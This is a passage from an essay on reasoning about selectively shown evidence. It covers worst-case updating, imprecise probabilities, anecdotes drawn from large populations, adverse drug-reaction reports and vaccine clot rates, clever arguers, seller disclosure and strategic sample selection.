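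Suppose your penalty is the number of times you would have to halve 1 to reach the probability you gave to the truth. Naive conditioning always gives the truth a probability of 1/4, so its penalty is always 2. With the cautious answer, the penalty is 1.58 if the die shows 1, 2, 5 or 6, and 2.58 if it shows 3 or 4, whichever message you hear. The average is 1.92. The quizmaster cannot change this, because you give 3 and 4 the same probability after either message. In this game, the cautious answer therefore has a lower average penalty than naive conditioning, whatever the quizmaster's method is.

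No other answer can guarantee a lower average. If the quizmaster tosses a coin to choose the message whenever the die shows 3 or 4, the true probabilities are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and stating them is the best anyone can do.

The same reasoning works for an urn of 100 balls in which every number of reds from 0 to 100 is equally probable. Seeing a red ball rules out only zero reds. Of the remaining possibilities, only an all-red urn had to produce a red ball, so its probability doubles from 1/101 to 2/101, while the others stay at 1/101 each. The expected share of red rises from 50% to only 51%, whereas a blind draw would have raised it to 67%.

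This seems too pessimistic, because few real senders try to be as uninformative as possible. A newspaper wants to sell copies and a company wants to look good. Van Ommen and colleagues accept this, but reply that their answer limits your average loss under any mechanism, including one that nobody designed. They add that it amounts to adopting a particular prior about how the quizmaster chooses messages, so it is consistent with a Bayesian approach. For the die, the two messages are equally likely under this prior when the number is 3 or 4, which many Bayesians would have assumed anyway.

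They leave open how much you lose by being cautious when the source is not hostile. You can lose quite a lot. In the warehouse of urns described earlier, betting on the colour of a marble drawn blind earns an average of $2.50 an urn, but a gambler who prepares for the worst will refuse to play. If a hostile helper always hands over a marble of the minority colour, however, a gambler who trusts the marble loses $20 on every urn. Caution makes most sense when the person who chooses what you see also profits from your mistakes.

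The worst-case answer can also depend on how the penalty is calculated. Van Ommen and colleagues prove that the answer is the same for a wide range of penalties in some games, including Monty Hall, but not in all. This dependence is awkward if the answer is supposed to be what you should believe, because your beliefs about an urn should not depend on how someone will score them.

### Declining to give a number

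Hutchison doubts that a guess about the procedure can give you a probability you can safely bet on. He returns to the scrutineer who shows one face of a coin, but now the observer does not know the rule and the scrutineer may stay silent after some draws. When the observer sees a head, the scrutineer might show heads only from two-headed coins, or never from two-headed coins. The observer can guess the rule and calculate a posterior from it, but the posterior is no more reliable than the guess and could be very far from how often the coin really has two heads.

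Hutchison does not decide whether the observer is entitled to hold such a probability. He considers the reply that probability is only a degree of belief, so the observer has no choice but to hold it, and objects that every logical truth has a probability of 1 under the standard axioms, yet people fail to believe many complicated ones. This is a fair objection to the idea that a probability is whatever someone happens to believe, but it doesn't settle what else the observer should believe about the coin.

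A Bayesian can agree that someone who guesses the wrong selection rule will lose bets, but so will someone with the wrong prior about the urn. The danger is greatest when the person offering the bet knows the rule. The offer is then itself evidence, and a Bayesian who takes it into account will often refuse the bet too. Shafer, however, holds that if the prisoner has no idea how the jailer chooses between the two names, the prisoner cannot make a good Bayesian argument at all.

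Another approach is to keep every possible mechanism, calculate the posterior for each, and report the whole range. Such beliefs are called *imprecise probabilities*. In *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, de Cooman and Zaffalon give the example of a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that is never wrong. A patient's test result is missing. Naive conditioning leaves the probability that the patient is healthy at 99%. But if only positive results go missing, the patient certainly has the disease, and if only negative results do, the patient certainly does not. The probability could therefore be anything from 0 to 1, and they see no way to narrow it except by finding out how results go missing. The range has the advantage that this information can narrow it but never contradict it.

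In the red ball example, this approach gives very little information if you allow every mechanism. The stranger might show red balls only from urns that are nearly all white, or only from urns that are nearly all red, so the expected share could be close to 0 or close to 1. If you allow only a blind draw and the two searches, the range is 1/2 to 2/3. Its width depends on which mechanisms you take seriously, which is a matter of judgment, as a prior is. Starting from complete ignorance does not solve this. Gong and Meng show that the usual rule for updating a range then never narrows it, however strong the data.

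Ranges can also widen when you learn something, which is called *dilation*. Before the jailer speaks, prisoner a has exactly a 1/3 chance of living. Afterwards the range is from 0 to 1/2, whichever name he hears. In another of Gong and Meng's examples, a trial randomly assigns one of two treatments to a patient called Oreta and the other to a patient called Tang. Before the assignment, the probability that Oreta will improve more than Tang is 1/2. Once you know who got which treatment, it could be anything from 0 to 1, because you don't know which treatment is better. Either assignment would have had this effect, so you could have predicted that learning the assignment would make you less sure. Shafer, commenting on their work, credits them with showing that updating becomes problematic once probabilities are imprecise.

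Dilation is less strange than it looks. Your ignorance about the treatments didn't matter until you learned the assignment, because random assignment gave each patient an equal chance of getting the better one. Still, someone who regarded the two treatments and the two patients as interchangeable would have stayed at 1/2 throughout, and the wider range isn't obviously an improvement.

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga argues that perfectly rational people never have imprecise probabilities. In his example, a stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. You might be tempted to give a range, such as 10% to 80%, for the probability that the next object will be toothpaste.

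Suppose someone offers you two bets, one right after the other. With the first, you lose $10 if the next object is toothpaste and win $15 if it isn't. With the second, you win $15 if it is toothpaste and lose $10 if it isn't. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain, so it would be foolish to refuse both. Someone with a single probability for toothpaste never refuses both, because the first bet is attractive below 60% and the second above 40%. But for someone whose range is 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at some probabilities in the range and bad at others. If that makes each bet optional, this person may turn down both.

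You could avoid this by always betting as if your probability were 45%, the middle of your range. Elga replies that this defeats the purpose of having a range, because evidence too vague to justify a belief of exactly 45% is also too vague to require you to bet as if you had one.

Bradley and Steele (2014) defend imprecise probabilities against Elga in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* They argue that people with such probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. This seems right for the two bets, at least if you know that both are coming and can stick to a plan. Taking both leaves you $5 better off than refusing both at every probability in the range, so you can rule out refusing both from the start.

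The two sides may also be closer than they appear. Elga's argument requires you to have a single probability, but it doesn't require everyone with the same evidence to have the same one. One person might reasonably put the expected share of red at 52% and another at 62%, because they have different opinions about strangers with urns, and both can accept that the ball doesn't settle the matter.

For many decisions, a rough opinion of how the instance was selected is enough. Suppose a helper in the warehouse hands the gambler a marble, and the gambler thinks the helper either drew it blind, with probability r, or searched for a colour picked by a coin toss. The marble shows the majority colour with probability 3/4 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, so a bet that its colour is the majority colour wins with probability 1/2 + r/4. With $10 to win and $20 to lose, the bet is worth taking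 if that probability is above 2/3, which requires r to be above 2/3 too. A gambler who is between 70% and 95% sure that the draw was blind should therefore bet, and one who is between 10% and 50% sure should not. Only a gambler whose range includes 2/3 needs to think harder about the helper or ask to watch the next draw.

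## When does an anecdote show how common something is?

*Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers*, a 2015 essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, began with a long list of news stories about cardiologists. According to these stories, cardiologists had performed hundreds of unnecessary operations for money, sexually harassed colleagues and, in one case, hired a hitman to kill a rival. Alexander then admitted that he had picked the profession more or less at random, after a cardiologist yelled at him for calling late at night. He knew of no evidence that cardiologists behave worse than anyone else.

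Alexander was illustrating what Alyssa Vance had named the "Chinese robber fallacy", attacking one group for a problem that other groups have just as much. There are over a billion Chinese people. If one in a thousand is a robber, someone who dislikes the Chinese can give a million true examples even if the stereotype is false. Describing one every ten seconds for twelve hours a day would take nearly eight months (Alexander says four, but that would mean working round the clock).

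A thousand examples may not support a stereotype much better than one does, though the usual objection, that you can't generalise from one example, suggests they would. A list of a million robbers from a population of a billion proves that at least one person in a thousand is a robber. But it gives no upper limit, since its compiler may have stopped early, and it doesn't show how many robbers there are in other groups.

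### A miracle a month

According to Littlewood's law, named after the Cambridge mathematician John Littlewood, an ordinary person can expect about one miracle a month, if a miracle is an event with a probability of one in a million. Someone who is alert for eight hours a day and notices one event every second will notice a million events in about 35 days.

The same thing happens across people. In 1989, the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller stated a "law of truly large numbers": in a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen. If a coincidence happens to one person in a million each day, a country of 250 million people will have 250 of them a day and over 90,000 a year.

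Gwern Branwen applies this to world news in *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media*. With about 8 billion people to report on, news organisations could fill all their coverage with extreme flukes, even if every report were accurate. Branwen argues that people in a village of 100 can learn something about their neighbours from ten anecdotes about bad behaviour there, but that ten from a "global village" of 10 billion let us learn "nothing, really" about everyone else.

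If ten anecdotes about bad behavior in a village of 100 people are about ten different villagers, at least 10% of the villagers have behaved badly. If the ten anecdotes are instead about ten different people from anywhere in the world, they show only that at least one person in a billion has behaved badly, which is true but of little use.

Branwen also points out that several reports may have a single cause. After the 2016 American election, many people took a series of threats against Jewish institutions as a sign that antisemites had become bolder. One man in Israel turned out to have made dozens of them. Reports with a common source should count as one report, as with the ten strangers who had the same employer.

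In a world this large, a single report may not even show that something can happen. If one person in a million would invent a particular story and spread it, about 8,000 people worldwide would do so, and you should expect to hear the story whether or not it has ever been true. A red ball proves that an urn contained red only if it came from the urn. Likewise, a report proves that something can happen only if it is true, which is often the most doubtful assumption when the report comes from a stranger on the other side of the world.

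### The size of the pool

Suppose that a fraction p of people have some experience, that their experiences are independent, and that you are sure to hear about one if it happened to anybody in a pool of N people. The probability that you hear a story is then

1 − (1 − p)^N

This formula is the same as the one for the stranger who prefers red and looks through several balls, with people instead of balls. The table shows how well one story distinguishes between population frequencies.

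| People in the pool | Chance of a story if p is 0.01% | Chance if p is 1% | Chance if p is 10% | Likelihood ratio, 1% against 0.01% | Likelihood ratio, 10% against 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.2% | 18% | 88% | 91 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | 64 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 10.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

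In a pool of a million, a story is almost certain at any of these rates, so hearing one doesn't help you choose between them. It does count against much smaller rates. If only one person in a hundred million had the experience, the chance of a story from a million people would be about 1%, so hearing one favours a rate of 0.01% over one in a hundred million by about 100 to 1. Roughly, a story from a pool of N people is good evidence against rates far below one in N, but does little to distinguish between higher rates.

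More stories don't help much until there are a lot of them. At a rate of 0.01%, a pool of a million contains about 100 cases, so a newspaper could report ten of them and you still couldn't tell 0.01% from 1%. If it reported 500 different cases, you could rule out the lower rate.

### When a story does help

Suppose you are considering an operation that leaves either 1% or 10% of patients in lasting pain, and you think the two rates are equally likely. You read about a patient in lasting pain, from a country where a million people have had the operation. The probability of the higher rate stays at 50%. If the patient is instead one of your 20 acquaintances who have had it, the probability rises to 83%. If you had picked one acquaintance without knowing how the operation went, and that person turned out to be in pain, it would rise to 91%.

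The pool is the people whose pain you would have heard about, which may be much smaller or larger than your circle of friends. If only three of your acquaintances have had the operation, the likelihood ratio is 9.1, almost as high as for one patient picked in advance. If each of 20 acquaintances would also have passed on stories from 20 other patients, the pool is over 400. Even at the lower rate, the probability that at least one of them is in pain is then about 98%, so a friend-of-a-friend story is almost no evidence for the higher rate here.

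A case you meet by chance can be as good evidence as one picked in advance. Suppose you ask the stranger next to you on a train about the operation, and they say they had it and are still in pain. People in pain may be more eager to talk about it, but for a single stranger this multiplies both likelihoods by the same factor, so the ratio is still 10. The ratio falls if you have been asking strangers for years and remember only this one.

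It also matters what you know about everyone else. The ratio of 4.8 for 20 acquaintances assumes you know only that *at least one* is in pain. If you know that the other 19 are fine, the likelihood is

20 × p × (1 − p)^19

The probability that exactly one of 20 acquaintances is in pain is 0.27 if the rate is 10% and 0.17 if it is 1%, so the evidence favours the higher rate by only 1.6 to 1. If exactly one of 100 acquaintances is in pain, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 1,250 to 1. Finding only one case after a long and thorough search is therefore a reason to think that such cases are rare. The same may be true of an advocate's one example, if the advocate looked hard for others and would have used them.

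A search can even give you the rate if you know how many cases it found and how many people it covered. Alexander uses stories of police brutality in the United States to show how seldom people know both numbers. He supposes that he hears of one horrible case a week and that the press misses 50 for every one it covers, which makes about 2,650 a year. That is one case a year for every 38 officers if there are 100,000 officers, one for every 380 if there are a million, and one for every 3,800 if there are ten million. He refuses to tell readers the real number of officers, because he wants them to notice that they had an opinion about the rate without knowing that number.

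The other guess in the calculation is that the press misses 50 cases for every one it covers. This guess is just as important and much harder to look up. Press coverage is a filter, like the stranger in the earlier example who hides some of the balls.

Stories can also mislead people about whether a rate is rising. In a 2015 poll that Alexander cites, 58% of likely American voters thought there was a "war on police". That year was on course to be one of the two safest since 1887, measured by officers killed with firearms. Even in a safe year, a country that size has enough murders of police officers to fill the news, so coverage could increase without any change in the danger.

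### Did the drug do it?

Doctors have argued for decades about what a single case shows. For example, a patient falls ill after taking a new drug, and the doctor reports it in a letter to a journal. The letter might be evidence about whether the drug can cause the illness, or about how often it does, but the two claims need different kinds of support.

*Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Venning, 1982) followed up 47 anecdotal reports from four leading medical journals in 1963 that seemed to be the first warnings of new side effects. Venning considered 28 convincing from the start, for example because the reaction happened immediately or returned when the patient took the drug again. The other 19 needed confirmation, and after 18 years only seven had received it.

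Of the 47 anecdotes, 35 turned out to be correct. But nearly two thirds of those supported only by the fact that the illness followed the drug were still unconfirmed. Venning accepted that some of these might be real side effects too rare for anyone to have reported again.

One of the unconfirmed reports was that the contraceptive pill causes hair loss. More reports arrived over the years, but Venning did not count them as confirmation, because hair loss is common anyway. But five patients were enough to show that degraded tetracycline, an antibiotic, causes a kidney disorder called Fanconi syndrome. Both the disorder and the use of degraded tetracycline were so unusual that he saw no reasonable doubt.

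The size of the pool explains the difference. Suppose a million people take a harmless drug. If an illness strikes one person in a thousand each month, about 1,000 of them will get it within a month of starting the drug, and their doctors could write 1,000 sincere letters. If it strikes one person in ten million, the expected number of coincidences is 0.1, and the chance of five or more is less than one in ten million. *The rarer the illness is without the drug, the fewer cases it takes to incriminate the drug.*

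For some injuries the expected number of coincidences is zero. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, describe four kinds of case in which they think a well-documented report is enough to establish that a drug did harm:

- The injury contains the drug, as when a patient's kidney stone consists mainly of a medicine they were taking.
- The injury's location or pattern gives the cause away, such as a mouth ulcer where someone has applied aspirin.
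- A test on the patient reproduces the reaction, for example by putting the drug on patches of skin and exposing some of them to ultraviolet light.
- The patient has an infection with the same microbe that was in the product, as can happen with a live vaccine.

In these cases it doesn't matter how many patients the doctor looked through. An event that cannot happen without the drug will not happen by coincidence, even among a million patients. A targeted search is then as good as a random draw, as it was for proving that an urn contained some red. Doctors still have to check that the case is of this kind, because a kidney stone with only a trace of the drug in it may have formed for some other reason and picked up the drug later.

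Aronson and Hauben add that further studies would still be necessary "to quantify the risk". The kidney stone proves that the drug can form stones, but it would look the same whether the drug formed them in one patient in ten or one in a million.

Most case reports are less conclusive, and few lead to further research. Loke, Price and colleagues (2006), in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, traced 63 suspected reactions that five journals had published in 1997. By 2003, nobody had examined 52 of them further, and controlled studies supported only three. This mostly shows that researchers did not follow up the reports, though it is sometimes a reason to dismiss them. The suspicions that nobody tested may still be correct.

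Doctors often have to judge a suspected drug reaction before all the test results are in. In the study *Unknown adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reports in a hospital setting*, later information strengthened or ruled out the suspected link in almost a quarter of the previously undescribed drug-reaction pairs.

### From five cases to a rate

A few cases can be strong evidence that a vaccine causes a side effect without showing how common it is, as with the blood clots that followed some Covid-19 vaccinations. *Thrombosis and Thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccination* (2021) described five Norwegian health workers who developed clots and a shortage of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot, within ten days of receiving the AstraZeneca vaccine. All five had high levels of an unusual antibody normally associated with heparin, a drug none of them had taken, so the clots were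 very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Unusually for a case report, the paper also gave the number of people vaccinated. The five cases came from just over 130,000 people, or about one in 26,000. Pavord, Scully and Hunt (2021) described 220 definite or probable cases in Britain in *Clinical features of vaccine-induced immune thrombocytopenia and thrombosis*, at a time when about 24 million people there had received a first dose. They estimated the rate to be at least one in 100,000 for people aged 50 or over and one in 50,000 for younger people. A later estimate for Europe and Australia, reported in CIDRAP's *Researchers pinpoint cause of rare but life-threatening blood clots*, is roughly one in 200,000.

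The first estimate was several times higher than the later ones. Age explains part of this, since the Norwegian patients were between 32 and 54. At the British rate for people under 50, a pool of 130,000 would have 2.6 cases on average, and five or more about 12% of the time. Selection may explain some of the rest. Many countries were using the vaccine, and doctors were most likely to notice the problem first in a place that had many cases by chance. Even when you know the number of cases and the size of the pool, the place where a problem is first noticed is not a random draw from all the places where it could have been.

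*Adenoviral Inciting Antigen and Somatic Hypermutation in VITT* (2026) has since traced the clots to antibodies against a protein in the virus that carries the vaccine. In people with certain variants of an antibody gene, a particular mutation can make these antibodies target one of the body's own proteins. This work establishes how the vaccine causes clots much more firmly than the five cases did, but estimates of how often it does so still come from counting patients and doses.

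In a more recent dispute, Prasad (2025), who ran the vaccine division at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told FDA staff in *Deaths in children due to COVID-19 vaccines and CBER's path forward* that Covid-19 vaccines had killed at least ten children. He based this on 96 deaths reported to a national database, and added that the real number was higher because reporting is voluntary and tedious.

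The FDA reviewers' report became public in 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*, an opinion piece that attacks Prasad's memo, the reviewers rated the vaccine's role as certain in none of the 96 deaths, probable in two, possible in five and unlikely in 62. They could not assess the other 27. "Possible" meant that a disease or another drug could also explain the death.

The opinion piece accepts that these vaccines have, in rare cases, caused fatal inflammation of the heart, so the two sides disagree mainly about how often this happens. The 96 reports are not enough to determine that. Prasad is right that some deaths probably went unreported, but the 62 unlikely cases show that reports also include deaths with other causes. Manufacturers had distributed more than 138 million doses for children, so seven deaths would be about one per 20 million doses. But the reviewers warned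 against using doses distributed as the size of the pool, and nobody knows whether seven is too high or too low.

### Two slogans

Economists like to say that the plural of "anecdote" is not "data". The blog Conversable Economist gives the example of a man who recommended Amazon and Tesla shares years before their prices soared. To judge his advice, you would also need to know which of his recommendations failed, which successful companies he overlooked and which failures he avoided. The psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris put these three possibilities, along with successful recommendations, in a "possibility grid" to remind people to ask about rates of success when they hear a success story.

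The number of advisers matters too. If each has a one in a thousand chance of naming both companies by luck, about ten out of 10,000 will do so, and those are the ones you will hear about.

Others reply that anecdotes *are* evidence, since a story is usually at least slightly more probable if the thing is common. Strictly speaking, this is true even of the pool of a million. The chance that nobody has a story to tell is about 4 in 10^44 at a rate of 0.01% and smaller still at 1%, so hearing one is evidence for the higher rate. But the effect is too small to notice, so anyone whose opinion shifts noticeably because of such a story has updated too much.

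The reply is much stronger for the 20 acquaintances, where one story multiplied the odds by 4.8, and stronger still for the kidney stone. The economists' saying is a good rule for stories that reach you from a large pool of unknown size, but a bad one for judging whether something can happen at all.

Anecdotes can also show how common something is if you choose the people before you hear their stories. *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* similarly recommends asking ten of your own followers instead of relying on ten online comments, or reading ten random stories instead of the ten most popular. Suppose you pick ten people who had the same operation, without knowing how it went, and three are in lasting pain. This favours a 10% rate of lasting pain over a 1% rate by about 500 to 1. Three equally sad stories from a newspaper would not have favoured either rate.

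## What can you learn from someone who chooses what to show you?

Newspapers choose stories that people will want to read, while a salesman chooses facts that will help him make a sale. The salesman's facts are *filtered evidence*, meaning true evidence that someone passes on or withholds depending on which conclusion it supports. Filtered evidence can mislead you badly, but if you know what the salesman wants, you can often infer what he left out.

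Yudkowsky imagines that someone has hired a clever arguer to sell you a box that might contain a diamond. The arguer can't legally lie, but he can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If you have to raise your probability of a diamond every time he mentions a fact like this, he can make you believe anything if he has enough signs to choose from.

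Yudkowsky recommends updating on the fact that the arguer mentioned the blue stamp, and not just on the stamp. The arguer would have mentioned better signs if there had been any, so his not mentioning them is evidence that there were none.

### The coin seller

A coin is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time, and you think the two are equally likely. A seller who wants you to believe it is biased flips it ten times out of your sight, then shows you every head and no tails. You see five heads.

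Each head is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as probable with the biased coin as with the fair one. Taken at face value, five heads therefore favour the biased coin by 1.6^5, or about 10.5 to 1. But you know that the seller flipped ten times and would have shown you any other heads, so the remaining five flips were tails. Each tail is only 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as probable with the biased coin. The likelihood ratio for all ten flips is

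1.6^5 × 0.4^5 ≈ 0.107

which favours the *fair* coin by about 9.3 to 1. The probability that the coin is biased is 10%, not 91%.

Now suppose the seller counts out the heads one at a time. After the fifth, you know only that there were at least five. The biased coin gives at least five heads 99% of the time and the fair one 62% of the time, so the probability that the coin is biased is 61%. If the seller then says there are no more heads, that probability drops to 10%.

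| Heads shown so far | Probability of the biased coin, taking the heads at face value | If the seller may have more to show | If the seller has finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 51% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 91% | 61% | 10% |
| 6 | 94% | 72% | 30% |
| 7 | 96% | 84% | 63% |
| 8 | 98% | 93% | 87% |

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that you should become doubtful as soon as you know a clever arguer is about to speak. Yudkowsky replied that your probability should start at a half, rise with every point the arguer makes, and drop sharply when he stops. Another reader added that if lightning killed the arguer before his first point, you would have learned almost nothing about the box. The same reader noted that you can sometimes lose confidence before the arguer stops, because people usually present their best arguments first, so a weak opening suggests that nothing better is coming.

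You need to know how many times the seller flipped the coin. If you think five flips and ten flips are equally likely, five heads favour the biased coin by only 1.3 to 1, which is weak evidence. With enough flips, a seller can find support for almost anything. The essay *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Ten thousand flips will produce about 100 tails, and by showing you only those, someone you wrongly trust to be impartial can convince you that the coin favours tails.

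### Why silence can give a seller away

Economists have studied when a seller gains by withholding information. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a box that could hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but may be vague. If the seller claims "at least six", the box must hold exactly six, because with seven the seller could have claimed "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, if the seller says nothing, the box is empty.

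Buyers who assume that a box without a label holds an average number of apples will expect too many. If they expected 50, every seller with more than 50 would add a label. The boxes without labels would then hold 25 on average, so sellers with between 26 and 50 would label theirs too, and so on down to the empty box. Economists call this *unravelling*.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who knows any number of facts about a product. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never give a report that makes the buyer think worse of the product than the full facts would. But a buyer who updates correctly cannot overestimate products on average. Since no salesman does worse than he would by revealing everything, and on average they do no better, each salesman does exactly as well as if he had revealed everything.

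Both arguments assume that the seller cannot get away with lying. Grossman considers facts that a buyer can check afterwards at no cost, such as the weight of a diamond. The buyer must also know that the seller has the information. Milgrom admits that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and suggests that a better model might make the number of facts uncertain.

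This last assumption matters a lot. Suppose every number of apples is equally probable, but only 90% of sellers know how many are in their box. The other 10% have to stay silent, and their boxes hold 50 apples on average. Sellers who know they have few apples can stay silent too and be mistaken for them. The unravelling stops when buyers expect about 24 apples in a box without a label, since only sellers with more than that gain by adding one. Even if 99% of sellers know, buyers should expect about 9 apples rather than zero, and if only half know, they should expect 41.

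Some facts are also too hard to prove. A used-car dealer cannot easily show how carefully the last owner drove, but can promise to pay for any breakdown. Grossman argues that warranties lead to a similar result. A buyer with a full warranty doesn't need to know how good the car is. A dealer who offers less is asking the buyer to bear a risk that the dealer understands better, so the buyer should take the weaker warranty as a sign that the car is bad.

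Buyers may also be unsure what the seller wants. In *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022), the buyer does not know how much the seller earns from each object, and the seller uses information to steer buyers towards the profitable ones. Buyers can end up worse off if the seller has to reveal these profits, because this removes the reason for steering and the seller may then reveal less about the objects.

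### When the best of ten is better than one at random

When a buyer has time for only a few facts, even a salesman willing to disclose everything has to choose which to report. Milgrom shows that the salesman can be expected to report the most favourable ones, and the buyer to assume that none of the others is better than the worst of these. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, prove that the buyer would not always prefer a random selection.

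Suppose a drug either has no effect or improves a patient's health by one point, and you think these equally likely. Each patient's result is the drug's effect plus luck, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If you see the result of one patient chosen at random and make your best guess about whether the drug works, you will be wrong 31% of the time. If you know that the company instead tried the drug on ten patients and showed you the best result, you will be wrong only 19% of the time.

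The best of ten results is on average 1.54 points above the drug's true effect, but you can subtract that. The remaining error comes from variation between one group of ten and the next. The best of ten varies less than a single result does, with a standard deviation of 0.59 instead of 1.

With a different distribution of luck, selection makes your guesses less accurate. Suppose luck follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so it is never negative, usually small, and occasionally very large. You then guess wrong 18% of the time if you see a random patient, and 31% of the time if you see the best of ten. The best result depends mainly on the luckiest patient's luck, which varies more than a random patient's.

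Di Tillio and colleagues give an exact condition for whether you are better off when the single result you see is the best of a larger number. Let F(x) be the probability that luck adds at most x to a result. If the graph of log(−log F(x)) bends downwards throughout, as it does for the bell curve, seeing the best of a larger number is always better for you. If the graph bends upwards throughout, as it does for the exponential distribution, seeing the best of a larger number is always worse. If the graph is a straight line, selection makes no difference to someone who knows how many results there were.

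For a simpler example, suppose the share of red balls in an urn is either 1% or 10%, with equal probability. If you guess the share from the colour of one blind draw, you will be wrong 45.5% of the time. If a stranger who prefers red looks at ten balls and shows you one, you will be wrong only 22% of the time, because a white ball now means that all ten were white. But if the share is either 50% or 90%, you will be wrong 30% of the time with a blind draw and almost 50% of the time with the stranger's ball, because the stranger will nearly always find a red one whichever share is correct.

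All this assumes you know about the selection. You will usually do worse if you don't know how many results the company chose from, and you may do much worse if you mistake the best result for a random one. In the bell-curve example, Di Tillio and colleagues find that someone who makes this mistake is no worse off when the company picks the better of two results, because the extra bad drugs they accept exactly balance the good ones they no longer reject. With the best of ten, they accept nearly everything and are wrong 49% of the time. An evaluator who starts out strongly inclined to reject can even gain from selection they don't notice, because they would otherwise have rejected many good drugs.

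How a researcher selects also matters. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) compares researchers who choose an unrepresentative group of patients, choose which patients get the drug, or choose which results to report. In its simple model, an evaluator who is hard to persuade is worse off in the first and third cases. The same evaluator can gain in the second, because the researcher uses knowledge of the patients to make the choice, which reduces the role of luck. In a laboratory study of such a game, also titled *Persuasion Bias in Science*, people playing the researcher behaved as predicted, but people playing the evaluator did not.

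Sometimes the researcher loses too, because the evaluator expects selection and stops believing good results. Both sides then benefit from a procedure that prevents the researcher from selecting. Di Tillio and colleagues find an early example in the writings of the 17th-century physician Jan Baptiste van Helmont, who challenged his rivals to divide several hundred patients by casting lots, with 300 florins going to whoever had fewer patients die. Modern researchers also assign patients at random, but some have held sealed envelopes up to the light to see which treatment the next patient would get. Trials that did not properly conceal the assignment reported effects about 40% larger than trials that did.

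Someone can choose what to show you without working against you. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) shows that companies and customers can both benefit when a company uses what it knows about people to decide what to tell them. A good teacher also chooses which examples to show, but does so for the pupil's benefit.

### Arguments that backfire

Once the coin seller has finished, the six heads lower the probability of the biased coin from 50% to 30%, even though they look like good evidence for it. The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar point in general terms on Econlib in 2019. When someone sends you an article in favour of a claim, he wrote, you should ask whether it is stronger or weaker than you expected, and become less confident of the claim if it is weaker. His example is a brilliant friend who keeps sending him links in support of "social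 justice". He finds them so poor that he now thinks even less of the movement.

If some outcomes would make you more confident in a claim, others must make you less confident, but hearing a weak argument need not be one of those. Suppose that if a claim is true, its advocate finds a strong argument 30% of the time, a weak one 50% of the time and none 20% of the time. If it is false, the figures are 5%, 25% and 70%. A weak argument then favours the claim by 2 to 1, because you would more often have heard nothing if the claim were false. One of Caplan's readers noted that, in the same way, a study can be weaker than most and still support its conclusion if you had not expected one so soon.

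Now suppose the advocate always finds something to say. The argument is strong 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A weak argument now counts against the claim by 4 to 1. *An argument backfires when you would have been more likely to hear it if its conclusion were false.*

Another reader thought that a mediocre argument from a brilliant person should lower your opinion of the person and raise your opinion of the claim. But it can lower both if you are unsure how hard your friend tried. Suppose your friend is equally likely to be the advocate just described or a careless person who sends a weak argument 90% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. A weak argument then lowers the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 39%, and the probability that your friend was trying from 50% to 36%. I think Caplan is too quick to assume that a link on social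 media is the best case his friend could make, since people often post links to please their own side.

Caplan also noticed that if silence counts as an admission of defeat, both sides have a reason to argue forever. This is unravelling again, and it can fail here too because people may be silent for other reasons. Some would lose friends by speaking, just as some sellers don't know how many apples they have. Caplan's solution is to build a reputation for speaking only when you have something new to add.

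An argument from someone with a motive still counts as evidence. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) points out that it is usually harder to make a convincing case for something false. Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" to dismiss whatever you dislike. If you already know a dispute well, an opponent's argument gives you no reason to suspect that there are facts you haven't heard, so you still have to address it. Caution is warranted when a subject is new to you and you have heard only one side. A second seller who wanted you to think the coin fair would show you all the tails, and between the two sellers you would see every flip. Courts rely on the same idea, though Yudkowsky adds that many questions have more than two sides.

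### Groups that filter

You can get around one person's filter by listening to many people, if their biases differ. In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, Zack Davis worries more about groups in which everyone has the same reason to leave something out.

Davis imagines a society divided into Blues and Greens. A third of all facts seem to help the Blues, a third the Greens, and a third neither. In a Green city, anyone who reports more than one blue fact for every three green ones risks losing friends or a promotion. Nobody has to lie, and there is no official censor.

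Suppose nine facts bear on some decision, three green, three neutral and three blue. Green partisans report the green and neutral facts and suppress the blue ones. Honest people who fear punishment also report all the green and neutral facts, but each dares to report only one blue fact. Different people choose different ones, so all three blue facts come out, each a third as often as each of the other six facts. Davis scores the discussion by its entropy, a measure of how evenly it covers the facts. Equal coverage of all nine scores 3.17, the partisans score 2.58, and the cautious honest people score 3.03.

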